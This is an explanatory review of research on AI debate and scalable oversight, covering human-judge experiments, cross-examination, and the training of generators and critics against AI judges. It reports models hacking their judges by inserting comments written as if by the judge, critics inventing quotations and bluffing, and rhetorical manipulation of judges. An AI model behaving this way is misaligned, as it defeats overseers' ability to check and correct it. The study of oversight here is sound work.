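Reviewers' decisions at work can seldom be checked against known correct answers, so observations of them tend to be single cases. In July 2026, during tests by the UK AI Security Institute, the maintainer of a software project refused code that an AI agent had submitted. Such a case shows that a reviewer can refuse an AI's work, but not how often reviewers do. Collecting more cases would probably make reviewers look better than they are, because a refusal is recorded immediately, while a wrong acceptance may go unnoticed until something breaks.

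### Why more questions are a weak check

The natural way to test a doubtful argument is to question whoever made it, and an experiment published by Bowman and colleagues in 2022 seemed to show that this works with AI. People who could question a model answered hard questions better than people without the model or the model alone, and participants said tactics such as cross-examination helped.

Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, people who ended up with the right answer had sent 4.5 messages on average, while those who ended up with a wrong one had sent 5.6. In a repeat of the experiment, the figures were 3.6 and 5.8. People probably sent more messages when a question was hard, so this doesn't show that sending messages made them less accurate. But it fits a simpler explanation of the original success, in which people answered the questions they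 knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. That strategy stops helping once the model can correctly answer every question the person can. On reading-comprehension questions, the number of messages was not detectably related to accuracy.

Cross-examination is informative only if an AI answers differently when it is wrong. Suppose an AI is right 75% of the time, and stands by its answer under questioning in 90% of the cases where it is right and 80% of those where it is wrong (the last two figures are invented). Standing firm then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.1, which should raise a reviewer's confidence only from 75% to 77%. Ten firm replies would add little more, because any mistaken belief behind the first would probably be behind the rest too.

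A retraction would be somewhat more informative. With the same figures, it would lower the reviewer's confidence to 60%, so the original answer would still be more likely right than wrong. Models do sometimes retract correct answers. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026), researchers persuaded GPT-4o-mini to abandon correct answers, and the model still answered wrongly when they repeated the original question without the argument. GPT-4 did the opposite with the consultants by holding to its answers, but this creates the same difficulty for a reviewer. If a model's reply depends mainly on how hard somebody pushes, neither a defence nor a retraction is strong evidence about whether the original answer was right.

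Questions work better when they expose a contradiction, as they did in some of those 40 successful conversations. Recchia and colleagues advised participants to clear the conversation and ask again, because the model tended to shape later replies to fit an earlier mistake. They expect looking for contradictions to fail against a model that deceives competently or has false beliefs that are consistent with each other. Wen and colleagues had already found that RLHF made a model contradict itself less when defending wrong answers.

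When Recchia and colleagues had GPT-3.5 imitate the long conversations of the first experiment's most successful questioner on 72 new questions, its accuracy rose from 75% to 84.9%. They think the length of the exchange mostly gave the model more room to reconsider. The original questioner may therefore have done little real checking of the AI. Room to reconsider helps when a model has made an unintentional mistake that it would correct on reflection, but it offers no protection if the model has a reason to keep its answer.

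The useful questions for the engineers are those whose answers they can check without the system, such as where the original logs are and which machines the memo's figures leave out. It would still help them to write down in advance which findings would make them refuse, because the freelancers could check the internet and still became more confident in wrong answers.

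## Debate experiments with human judges

Questioning a single AI system is a weak check. Experiments with human judges test whether adding an opponent helps them reach the right answer, usually by comparing debate with consultancy, where there is no opponent. One debater normally defends the right answer and the other a wrong one, so every mistaken verdict accepts a wrong answer, and the judges' error rate in a debate is also their false acceptance rate.

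### Debates between people

The first experiments, reported by Parrish and colleagues in two 2022 papers, used debates between people on hard reading-comprehension questions. The debates had one turn in the first paper and two in the second, and neither version helped judges answer the questions. Carro and colleagues describe these as short debates without full access to the information and contrast them with a later experiment in which the debaters had a source text that the judge couldn't see.

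That later experiment, by Michael and colleagues in 2023, found a clear benefit. Its 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, served as both debaters and judges. The questions were about science fiction stories. On each turn a debater could write up to 750 characters, of which up to 250 could be quotations verified by the software. The two debaters together could therefore reveal at most about 1.8% of an average story per round.

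After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and chose whether to stop or continue. Her score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability she gave the right answer, minus 0.05 for every extra round. A judge who put 60% on a wrong answer lost about 1.3 points, while one who put 95% on it lost about 4.3. Her best strategy was to report her actual confidence and to continue only if she expected another round to reduce her uncertainty enough to outweigh the penalty.

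Judges chose the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. A consultant had twice as much space per turn as a debater. Debates were about a third shorter than consultancies.

Michael and colleagues examined why judges went wrong. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. In 33%, the judge had stopped too early, either after one round or just after changing her mind, so nobody could answer her final line of reasoning. In consultancies, 52% of mistakes happened because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence. Michael and colleagues expect more skilful arguers to improve debate and make consultancy worse, because they should miss less as debaters and hide evidence better as consultants. When GPT-4 argued in place of people, they found no difference between the two protocols, perhaps because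 GPT-4 was not yet good enough at either debating or deceiving.

The comparison wasn't perfectly controlled, because the team began collecting debates in February 2023 but devised the consultancy version only in June. By then the judges had more practice, which would tend to favour consultancy, so the timing probably doesn't explain debate's lead.

### Persuasive debaters and verified quotations

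*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* reported the highest accuracy of any of these experiments. It used the same kind of question, but GPT-4-Turbo wrote the arguments. The researchers recruited 30 people as judges and kept 21, choosing them by how well they explained their verdicts and how much they agreed with one another, without using the answer key. In each of three rounds, each debater wrote up to 150 words and a consultant up to 300, so judges had about the same amount to read in both formats.

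Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers. Consultancy did badly mainly when the consultant defended a wrong answer. Letting judges question the debaters made no difference to the judges' accuracy, which surprised the researchers but fits the weak results of questioning a single AI. Judges were more often right when they were confident, with 94% accuracy on the roughly two thirds of verdicts they gave with at least 75% confidence.

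Software checked every quotation against the story and marked it as verified if the words matched, and the researchers told judges to trust only verified quotations. Without this check, a debater defending a wrong answer could invent a scene to support it, and a judge who couldn't open the story would not be able to tell. The check covers only the wording, so a genuine quotation can still mislead if the next sentence in the story reverses its meaning, but the opponent can then quote that sentence. When judges got a debate wrong, the most common cause was that the honest debater argued weakly, usually because it had chosen its quotations badly.

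The title's claim about persuasion rests on a tournament between 20 AI debaters. The researchers measured a debater's persuasiveness by its win rate, which is how often a judge picked its answer. Some answers are easier to defend than others, so they had each pair of debaters swap sides and averaged the results. They then converted the win rates into ratings on the Elo scale used in chess, on which a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time. Calculating these ratings doesn't require knowing the correct answers, so a developer could use the same measure on questions that nobody can answer yet.

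To make a debater more persuasive, the researchers had it write up to 32 versions of an argument. Another model, which hadn't seen the story, chose the version most likely to convince the judge. It isn't obvious why this should help anyone find the truth, because the wrong side becomes more persuasive too. When two copies of one model debate, their general skill cancels out. What matters is how much better the model argues for right answers than for wrong ones. If $E_C$ is its rating when it defends right answers and $E_I$ its rating when it defends wrong ones, the predicted chance that the judge picks the right answer is

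$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_I-E_C)/400}}.$$

Suppose, with invented ratings, that a weak debater rates 20 points higher when it defends the right answer than when it defends the wrong one. The judge would be right 53% of the time. If a stronger debater's advantage were 200 points, the judge would be right 76% of the time. In the tournament, this advantage did grow as debaters became more persuasive. A likely reason is that stronger debaters used more and longer verified quotations, and a story usually contains more text supporting the right answer than the wrong one.

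Consultants showed the opposite trend. The same selection of arguments made them relatively better at defending wrong answers, and judges became less accurate. The researchers suggest that models trained on human feedback already argue well for right answers, which leaves more room for improvement when they defend wrong ones.

The title claims too much. AI models judged the whole tournament, but the reported results for human judges come from debaters of a single strength, so the experiment doesn't show that more persuasive debaters make human judges more accurate. It also tested only an information gap. The debaters often conceded when defending a wrong answer, and the researchers adjusted their instructions to reduce this. Part of the advantage of defending the correct answer may therefore come from the models' training to be honest, and the paper acknowledges that debate may not work with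 deceptive models. "More persuasive" here means better at winning debates in which the evidence can be checked. In the political conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues studied, changes that made AI systems more persuasive tended to make them less accurate.

### Judges with opinions of their own

Overseers usually have opinions about their own work already, whereas people have none about an obscure science fiction story before they read it. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose COVID-19, a subject on which people disagree strongly. They screened 650 people and selected 68 judges, half with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The judges assessed 121 claims that experts had checked against scientific papers. One true claim was that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical masks do, which someone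 who believes in masks might reject because it sounds critical of them.

GPT-4o made the arguments and could cite reference sources. The judges gave a verdict before each session, asked questions over three rounds, and then gave a second verdict. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debates but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% across 448 consultancies.

Mainstream and sceptical judges both gained about seven points from debate. With consultancy, mainstream judges lost 7.5 points and sceptical judges gained 5. As a result, debate beat consultancy by 15.2 points among mainstream judges but by only 4.7 among sceptical ones, and the smaller difference could be chance. The difference was smaller among sceptical judges because consultancy helped them too.

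Rahman and colleagues also report that judges ended up agreeing with the consultant in about 84% of the sessions in which it was right and 63% of those in which it was wrong. As evidence that the consultant was right, the judge's agreement therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1.3, even lower than the 1.8 for Claude in the quiz by Liu, Salvi and colleagues. When a wrong consultant argued against a judge who had started out right, the judge gave up the right answer about half the time. With debate, the false acceptance rate was 30%.

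Debate also made judges' confidence more accurate. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a stated probability and the actual outcome, so lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25, which is better than judges did after consultancies.

### Unfamiliar science, without quotations

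The newest evidence comes from two experiments published in October 2026, both with lower accuracy than the earlier ones. In the one by Carro and colleagues, on unfamiliar science, the AI debaters had no hidden text and no verified quotations. Each wrote three contributions of up to 100 words, and the judges were not allowed to look anything up. The 507 participants were spread over five versions of the experiment. In the two simplest, 92 people judged a debate alone and 80 questioned a single consultant. The published percentages imply these numbers of people:

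| Protocol | Right before | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 38 of 92 (41.3%) | 19 | 4 | 53 of 92 (57.6%) |
| Consultancy | 41 of 80 (51.3%) | 16 | 18 | 39 of 80 (48.8%) |

The consultant changed people's minds at similar rates whether they started out right (about 44%) or wrong (about 41%). Debate changed fewer minds, mostly for the better. Only 11% of the people who started out right switched, while 35% of those who started out wrong corrected their answer.

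The judges' starting accuracy was 41.3%, below the roughly 50% expected from guessing, because of how the researchers chose the judges and wrote the questions. They first asked each person a general question, such as whether anyone has built aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound, and made sure that about half the judges held the false view. They had written the wrong answer to each specific question to fit that false view.

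Someone who thinks supersonic airliners never worked will naturally conclude that American policy in the 1970s supported research, because there would have been no flights to ban. But someone who has heard of Concorde could believe either answer. Judges with the false general view therefore started at 20% on the specific questions and those with the true view at 62%, and the average of the two groups was below chance.

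Accuracy rose 16 points, from 41% to 57.6%, but it would have risen to about 50% even if the debates had merely confused every judge into guessing. The pattern of changes suggests that the debates did more than that, since guessing would have led many more judges to abandon correct answers. Still, with 92 judges, the difference between 57.6% and 50% could be chance, as could debate's nine-point lead over consultancy's final score. After the debate, 39 judges were wrong, including 25 of the 45 who had begun with the false general view.

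People's confidence predicted their accuracy less well here than in the experiment with verified quotations. Among people who talked to a consultant, confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, while accuracy slipped. After debates, people were right 75% of the time when their confidence was at least 85, but they were that confident in only about a quarter of their verdicts.

Carro and colleagues wrote the statements themselves and didn't have experts check them. At least one looks disputable. They counted as true the general statement that 3D printing has "enabled the artificial fabrication of human organs", which a well-informed judge might reject because printed tissue is a long way from a working kidney. A few doubtful statements wouldn't explain the difference between debate and consultancy, but they could make judges look less accurate than they are.

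### Votes and discussions

Carro and colleagues tested after the fact whether several judges might do better than one by sorting people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three. The majority vote was right 62.5% of the time after the debate, up from 43.1% before it. When the researchers weighted each vote by the judge's stated confidence, so that one very sure judge could outvote two doubtful ones, accuracy after the debate reached 65.3%, the best result for any of their human protocols.

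Majority voting seems to have improved accuracy about as much as you would expect from combining independent votes. In the three versions of the experiment that supplied these judges, 58.6% of individuals were right after the debate. A majority of three independent judges with that accuracy would be right about 63% of the time. Majority voting also makes a group less accurate than its members when most of them are wrong. Groups in which most people had begun with the false general view were right only 44% of the time, even with weighted votes, compared with 86% for the other groups.

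Only two more of the 72 groups chose the right answer with weighted votes than with plain ones, which is too small a difference to rely on. With weighted votes, 25 groups still chose the wrong answer.

Discussing the debate made judges more confident without clearly improving their accuracy. In another version, 127 people read a debate, gave a verdict and then discussed it in small groups for three to ten minutes. Accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it, but average confidence rose from 66 to 71. In a further version, each person discussed the debate with two AI models that argued for opposite answers. Accuracy went from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could easily be chance, and confidence rose again. These results give the five engineers a reason to vote separately after reading both sides, before they hear how sure their colleagues are.

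### Rhetoric that nobody answered

The other recent experiment, *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether one debater can gain an advantage through style. Its 369 participants each read one debate about a detective story they hadn't seen. One side accused the real culprit, and the other accused an innocent suspect whom many readers of the original story had blamed. The researchers told the AI debaters to stick to the facts of the story, and gave participants a bonus for naming the culprit.

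In most of the debates, one side used a technique that exploits a known weakness in human judgement. It made a favourable claim early to influence how the judge read what followed, used logical fallacies or technical jargon, or wrote more. The researchers gave each technique to the truthful side in some debates and to the untruthful side in others, so that they could separate its effect from that of the evidence.

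On average, the techniques moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward whichever side used them, with an uncertainty range of 2.9 to 14.2 points. In an evenly balanced case, the manipulating side would win about 59% of the time. The estimates for individual techniques ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for extra length. Few participants saw each technique, so none of these estimates was statistically significant on its own, and overseers can't use them to decide which technique to forbid first.

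The researchers also tested each manipulated debate on six AI models, and kept it only if at least one model moved toward the manipulated side and none moved away. If a debate failed, they generated another. The 8.6 points therefore measure techniques that had already swayed at least one model, and unselected techniques would probably have less effect. But an AI system that has learned to win arguments would also keep the techniques that work, so the selection may make the experiment more like the situation an overseer would face.

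A bigger limitation is that the opponent couldn't respond to the manipulation. The researchers made one side manipulative by rewriting its arguments but left the other side's speeches unchanged, so the opponent's rebuttal answered an earlier version of the argument. Debate is supposed to work through replies such as pointing out a fallacy or asking for plain language. The experiment shows that manipulation can sway judges when nobody mentions it, but not whether an opponent who noticed it could undo the effect.

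Some evidence suggests that noticing bias helps judges resist it. About 30% of the people who read a manipulated debate could say which side was biased. They had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everybody else. However, they identified the biased side after giving their verdict, so some may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it.

Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The researchers interpret this as an effect of speaking order, but each of the four stories was always debated in the same order, so two of the stories may have been harder. The two figures average about 52%, little better than guessing.

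### When judges pick the truthful side

The table compares the five experiments. The last column gives the likelihood ratio of a judge's verdict as evidence, which is the share of right verdicts divided by the share of wrong ones. This assumes that judges are equally accurate whichever answer is true, and the ratio also reflects what they already believed.

| Experiment | What the judge had to go on | Before or without help | Consultancy | Debate | Likelihood ratio of a debate verdict |
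|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | Human debaters, verified quotations from a story | Close to chance | 74% | 84% | 5.3 |
| *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* | AI debaters, verified quotations from a story | 60% | 78% | 88% | 7.3 |
| Rahman and colleagues | AI debaters citing sources on COVID-19 | 63% | 60% | 70% | 2.3 |
| Carro and colleagues | AI debaters on unfamiliar science, nothing verified | 41% | 49% | 58% | 1.4 |
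| *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* | AI debaters on a detective story, often with manipulation | Not measured | Not tested | About 52% | 1.1 |

If an engineer initially thinks there is a 30% chance that dropping the approvals is safe, a favourable verdict with a likelihood ratio of 7.3 should raise her estimate to 76%, but one with a ratio of 1.4 should raise it only to about 37%. She therefore needs to know which of these experiments her debate resembles.

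Researchers have tested the presence of an opponent more directly than any other condition for success. Four of the experiments compared debate with consultancy, and people did better with debate each time, though the difference in final accuracy in the experiment by Carro and colleagues could be due to chance. The evidence for the other conditions is weaker.

Checkable quotations appear to make judges much more accurate. Human judges were right at least 84% of the time in the two experiments with such quotations and at most 70% of the time in the others. But the experiments also differed in subject, length and difficulty, so the effect on human judges is an inference. The only direct test used AI judges, which became less accurate when debaters could argue but not quote. If the engineers set up a debate about the memo, software could certify excerpts from the company's logs in the same way.

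The claim that debate works better with an information gap than with a capability gap is also an inference, because none of these experiments varied the kind of gap for human judges. Carro and colleagues do suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks.

The detective story results are a reason not to rely on this too much, because those judges also lacked a text and still did little better than guess. In a good mystery, the facts point to the wrong person until somebody draws the right inference. Perhaps an information gap is easy to close only when seeing the missing facts is enough to settle the question. A judge can learn the number of refused requests this way, but not how the system will behave without approvals.

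Debate seems to need a skilled honest debater, and some of the evidence for this is direct. Michael and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy when people argued but not when GPT-4 did, though they didn't fully control that comparison. Less directly, in both experiments with verified quotations, the most common failure was that an honest debater missed or misused good evidence. A second copy of the memo's author would be a poor opponent if it preferred to lose, however well it could argue.

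Weak prior beliefs seem to help too, but researchers can't randomly assign beliefs. Among judges in the COVID-19 debates who started out wrong, 62% of those with low confidence corrected themselves, compared with 33% of those with high confidence. People may be surest about the claims that are hardest to correct, so confidence itself may not be the cause. In the experiment on unfamiliar science, judges with the false general view gained more from debate than the others, but ended at 44%, compared with 70% for the others.

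The engineers generally think the system is usually right. If they therefore assume it is right about the approvals, a good opposing argument may persuade some of them without changing the majority view.

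## Experiments with AI judges, and training against the judge

A system trained through debate would learn from its judges' verdicts, but none of the AI debaters in those human experiments had done so. Testing such training with human judges would take far too long. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained very small models for at least 150 steps with 64 verdicts per step, so even the shortest run needed 9,600 verdicts. At five minutes per verdict, a person would need 800 hours to judge that run, and Wang did 42 runs.

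Researchers therefore use a weaker AI model in place of the human overseer. It costs little, and a stronger model can train against it for thousands of steps. Companies may do the same in practice, because a single attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens (words or pieces of words). *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* predicts that developers will have current models supply the reward for training the next generation. People would write the rules of the debate and audit the results, but they wouldn't judge individual answers.

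Early results with AI judges were mixed. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, debate beat consultancy on every type of task. But it clearly beat letting the judge answer alone only when the debaters could quote a text the judge hadn't seen. That study did not train its debaters, but *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) did, and reported more accurate verdicts as a result.

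### Adding a critic to the training

The most informative training experiment so far comes from Google DeepMind, which published *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* in August 2026. RLAIF, reinforcement learning from AI feedback, works like RLHF except that an AI model gives the ratings. Each round of the debate version went as follows:

1. A generator received a competition mathematics problem, reasoned in private and wrote a solution with a final answer.
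2. A critic read the problem and the solution, also reasoned in private, and wrote a short critique. The critic was the same model as the generator with different instructions.
3. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read everything except the private reasoning and judged whether the final answer was correct. It did this eight times.
4. The generator's reward was the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic got the rest. If six of the eight verdicts favoured the generator, it earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25.
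5. Training adjusted the model in both roles but never changed the judge.

Since the two rewards always add up to one, any gain for one side is an equal loss for the other. The judge could solve about two thirds of the problems by itself. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon passed it. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only for measurement, because a developer who had such answers wouldn't need a judge.

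They measured judge hacking by how closely the judge's verdicts matched the truth. Let $a$ and $b$ be the numbers of right and wrong answers that the judge accepts, and $c$ and $d$ the numbers of right and wrong answers that it rejects. The Matthews correlation coefficient is

$$\frac{ad-bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(a+c)(b+d)(c+d)}},$$

which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts have nothing to do with the truth. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70 of 100 solutions are right, and the judge accepts 65 of those and 8 of the 30 wrong ones. The coefficient is 0.68. If the generator then learns to fool it, so that it accepts 69 of the right solutions and 25 of the wrong ones, the coefficient drops to 0.29. The share of correct verdicts falls only from 87% to 74%, which makes the damage look smaller than it is.

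With no critic, the generator's reward kept rising while its accuracy rose and then fell. The generator had learned to insert comments written as if by the judge or a critic. These appeared in about 90% of its solutions by the time training was 30% complete, and later in nearly all of them. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

With a critic, the judge stayed about as reliable as it had been at the start. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic, and stayed near its peak. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. The two-point gain is small, but the stability could matter a great deal to a developer without an answer key, who can't see accuracy start to fall because the reward is still going up.

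The 45% figure is uncertain because it depends on a single training run with the correct answers. Slower learning may also explain some of the stability, since the debate runs used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate and only half of each batch trained the generator. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because both sides seem to have stopped improving about 40% of the way through training, and accuracy didn't collapse afterwards.

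### Why the critic needed a word limit

In preliminary runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, and the generator's accuracy collapsed. This happened partly because the judge favoured longer text, and partly because the critic could fit its attack to a finished solution, while the generator had to write something that would survive any attack. Speaking last may also be an advantage in itself. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), AI models debated moral dilemmas and other questions of opinion, and an AI judge favoured whichever side spoke second.

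A critic that always wins also ruins the training. If the judge rejects right and wrong solutions alike, both get the same reward, so the training doesn't steer the generator toward right ones.

The DeepMind researchers tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words on the critique and took away reward for going over. Training was stable at all three lengths, and peak accuracy was similar. At 150 words the critic became more aggressive, using bold type and emphatic language, and occasionally dominated. But a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain, particularly to a judge that couldn't have found it alone. The researchers think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless something restrains the players.

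Even with a limit, the critic wasn't honest. Its standard instructions were to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By the end it rarely conceded anything, because conceding lowered its reward. It pointed out steps that the generator had skipped, but it also quibbled about the wording of problems.

The developer can tolerate misleading critiques as long as the generator learns to answer correctly, because after training the developer discards the critic and keeps only the generator's first answer. The five engineers, however, would read the critique of the memo and act on it, so a misleading one matters to them. This kind of training might make the next memo more accurate and still produce a critic that gives bad advice on this one.

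### Weaker judges and other remedies

The researchers also weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning first and limiting its response to under 50 words. The generator then hacked the judge much faster. Adding a critic helped, but the critic relied on bluffing. It made up quotations from the solution, which quotation-checking software would have caught, and claimed that the generator had misread the problem. The judge often accepted these claims. When the generator could reply, the judge focused more on the mathematics, and accuracy came close to what the stronger judge had achieved with a critic and no reply. With the stronger judge, a reply had made no difference in preliminary tests.

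Two remedies that didn't use a critic failed. Asking the judge to pick the better of two solutions led to faster hacking. Making the generator write short numbered steps, which should have been easier to check, lowered peak accuracy and eventually led to worse hacking than using no remedy.

In a further test, the researchers told the generator to give wrong answers. It did so at first, and sometimes wrote that it was supposed to be wrong. Training on the judge's verdicts soon overrode the instruction, with or without a critic, and the generator went back to solving the problems. The researchers call this a relatively mild test. An instruction in plain text is probably much easier to train away than an aim that a system acquired in training and learned to conceal.

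### A similar game with a worse critic

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* compares its results with those of Wells and colleagues, who trained an open Qwen model in a similar game in 2026. The generator's accuracy also rose in that experiment, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious critiques, and judge hacking got worse as training continued.

A generator can improve while its judge deteriorates. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the critic gets the judge to reject 70% of correct solutions and 90% of wrong ones. A correct solution then gets an average reward of 0.3 and a wrong one 0.1, so training still favors correct solutions. But an overseer who used the same judge to screen proposals would reject most of the correct ones.

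The DeepMind researchers attribute the difference mainly to the difficulty of the task. The Qwen model could already solve most of its problems, and its answers were easy to judge. The researchers think this is why Wells and colleagues limited the model's private reasoning to 768 tokens. In the DeepMind experiment, the model still had to learn both to solve problems and to criticise solutions, and a critic that can still improve its skills may have less need of tricks.

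This explanation is plausible but untested. The two experiments used different models, problems and training methods, and nobody has changed the difficulty while holding the rest fixed. The DeepMind critic also hacked its judge on hard problems until the researchers limited the length of the critic's output, so difficulty alone is not enough protection.

### When a critic helps at all

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* describes more precisely when a critic is useful, though it measures only the judge's verdicts and involves no training. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal paired five stronger models with weaker judges on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. The judge saw the whole problem and the proposed answer, so there was no information gap. The critic could agree or disagree with the answer.

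In three of the five pairings, the judge did clearly better with the critic than with open consultancy. The share of wrong answers that the judge accepted fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while the share of right answers it rejected stayed about the same. Accepting fewer wrong answers is especially valuable in training, because rewarding a wrong answer reinforces the flawed reasoning behind it.

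In the other two pairings, the critic made no detectable difference. Unlike in the successful pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge summarised the critic's view instead of checking it. In one of these pairings, the judge had worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of the correct verdicts it gave without a critic. With a critic, that share fell to between 16% and 31%.

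An engineer could react the same way, reading the second copy's objections and then not opening the logs. But the result is at best a well-supported hypothesis, because there were only five pairings and the successful ones also used the more capable models.

Judges may be able to learn to use a debate. In *GPT-3.5 judges can supervise GPT-4o debaters in capability asymmetric debates*, two weak judges trained on 500 debates with known answers were about six points more accurate when they could read a debate by the strongest debaters. Without that training, no debater made GPT-3.5 more accurate than a judge trained only on the questions and answers.

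A critic that knows the right answer may still fail to convince the judge of it. The DeepMind researchers found that a critic learned to classify solutions well when they rewarded it for correct classifications, but improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. They suggest that the judge may have been too hard to persuade, or its verdicts too inconsistent for the critic to learn from.

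It is unclear whether the critic has to train alongside the generator. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, imitated training by having Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each problem and favouring those that a weaker judge rated highest. On programming problems this lowered accuracy, which is judge hacking on a small scale. Adding a critic reversed the effect. Favouring the most damaging critiques, to imitate training the critic too, made no measurable difference.

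The DeepMind researchers reached the opposite conclusion after preliminary runs in which a critic that didn't learn was no better than no critic. The difference may be due to how strongly each generator was optimized. Choosing the best of ten or twenty solutions gives a model few chances to find what a fixed critic always misses, whereas a long training run gives it thousands. Arcadia Alignment's main results also come from only 28 questions.

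### What sets the pace of judge hacking

If judge hacking depends mainly on how far the AI system is ahead of its judge, any fixed judge will become less safe as systems improve. If it depends mainly on the judge's own quality, a better judge would help however capable the system is. The DeepMind test with a weakened judge can't distinguish these possibilities, because it lowered the judge's quality and widened the gap at the same time.

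Wang tried to separate them by training two small Qwen models on school mathematics problems against several judges, without a critic. The judges answered yes or no without reasoning first. The table shows the seven judges that Wang used with the smaller model, which solved 33% of the test problems before training. At the start, Wang set each judge's standard so that it accepted 80% of right answers.

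| Judge (billions of parameters) | False acceptance rate, at the start and late in training | Model's accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (7) | 16%, 47% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 (8) | 28%, 76% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5 (3) | 27%, 86% | 25% |
| OLMo 2 (7) | 27%, 89% | 21% |
| Llama 3.2 (3) | 45%, 91% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5 (1.5) | 45%, 99% | 9% |
| OLMo 2 (1) | 43%, 99% | 2% |

The worst judges ended up accepting nearly everything from a model that had almost lost the ability to solve the problems. Even the best judge accepted close to half of the wrong answers. The mistakes could be as simple as an addition error. In one solution that the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted, the larger of the two models correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

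Across all 12 combinations of model and judge, judges that were better at telling right from wrong answers at the start were fooled less badly by the end (correlation −0.69, plausible range −0.94 to −0.14). Two comparisons that Wang planned in advance also count against the gap explanation. If that explanation were right, the judge with the larger lead over its model in one comparison would have resisted being fooled for at least as long as the other judge, but its model fooled it 3.5 times sooner.

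Wang says that 12 combinations can't formally separate the two explanations. Almost all the judges were also larger than the models they judged, whereas overseers worry about the reverse. The results are therefore better evidence that being larger doesn't protect a judge than that judging a larger model is harmless.

### From AI judges to people

Debate may help people more than it helps these judges. When Carro and colleagues tested debates on unfamiliar science, people became more accurate, while the weaker AI judges mostly didn't. If that holds elsewhere, experiments with AI judges understate how much an opponent would help the five engineers. But those debaters hadn't trained against anyone, so the comparison can't show whether people would also do better than AI judges against a system that had learned its judge's weaknesses.

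AI judges often resemble the models they judge. Both models in the DeepMind experiment belong to the Gemini 2.5 family, and the researchers acknowledge that the two models have similar designs and training data. Such a judge may overlook the same mistakes as the generator, while a person might notice them. However, the judge that best resisted Wang's Qwen model was another Qwen model. It was also the best of the seven judges at spotting wrong answers, so its ability may have outweighed any shared blind spots.

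A frozen judge also doesn't learn from experience, so the generator could impersonate it in solution after solution, which a person would surely have noticed before long. People who took the quiz by Liu and colleagues became more resistant to Claude's bad advice. People also differ from one another, so a trick that works on one reviewer may fail on the next. But people get tired, and they may pay less attention to the last critique of a long day than to the first. Some tricks also work on more than one person, since the models that Wen and colleagues trained on predicted human approval fooled people who hadn't taken part in the training.

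AI judges can be easy to persuade, even when the persuader hasn't been trained against them. *Jagged Judges* (2026), from Meta, tested nine leading models on tasks such as deciding whether a text was toxic or written by AI. Trivial changes, such as asking again, changed only 2% to 9% of verdicts. Scripted objections changed 25% to 71%, depending on the judge, and an AI persuader with ten turns to adapt its objections changed 62% to 91%.

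Where the right answer was known, most of these changes were from right to wrong, partly because a judge that starts out mostly right has more right verdicts than wrong ones to change. The researchers chose cases on which judges were likely to be uncertain, so verdicts would probably change less often on ordinary ones. They didn't put the same pressure on people, but the figures are a reason not to let the memo's author argue at length with an AI model that the engineers use as a reviewer.

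The subject matter may limit these results more than the kind of judge does. A math problem has an answer, so a critic can sometimes settle a dispute by pointing to one bad step. The DeepMind researchers expect judges to have much more trouble telling persuasive arguments from sound ones when no such answer exists, as with the memo's claim about how the system will behave without approvals.

The engineers could still ask how the company trained the system. If an AI judge supplied the reward, they should ask for its false acceptance rate late in training, measured on problems with known answers that the company kept out of training. They can't infer this rate from a rising reward, since the reward also rose when the generator was impersonating the judge.

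## Limiting how the AI may argue

The engineers can't stop the system from being good at arguing, but they can set rules for how it argues with them. They could accept arguments only in writing, limit their length, wait before deciding, or let only certain people deal with the system. Each rule removes an advantage that has nothing to do with being right, so the rule's value depends on how much of the system's persuasiveness comes from that advantage.

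### Writing instead of talking

An AI that argues by memo can't use tone of voice or press an engineer for an answer while she is still thinking. The memo is also a record, so a colleague who wasn't in the room can read the system's exact claims, and the company can compare its predictions with what happened a year later.

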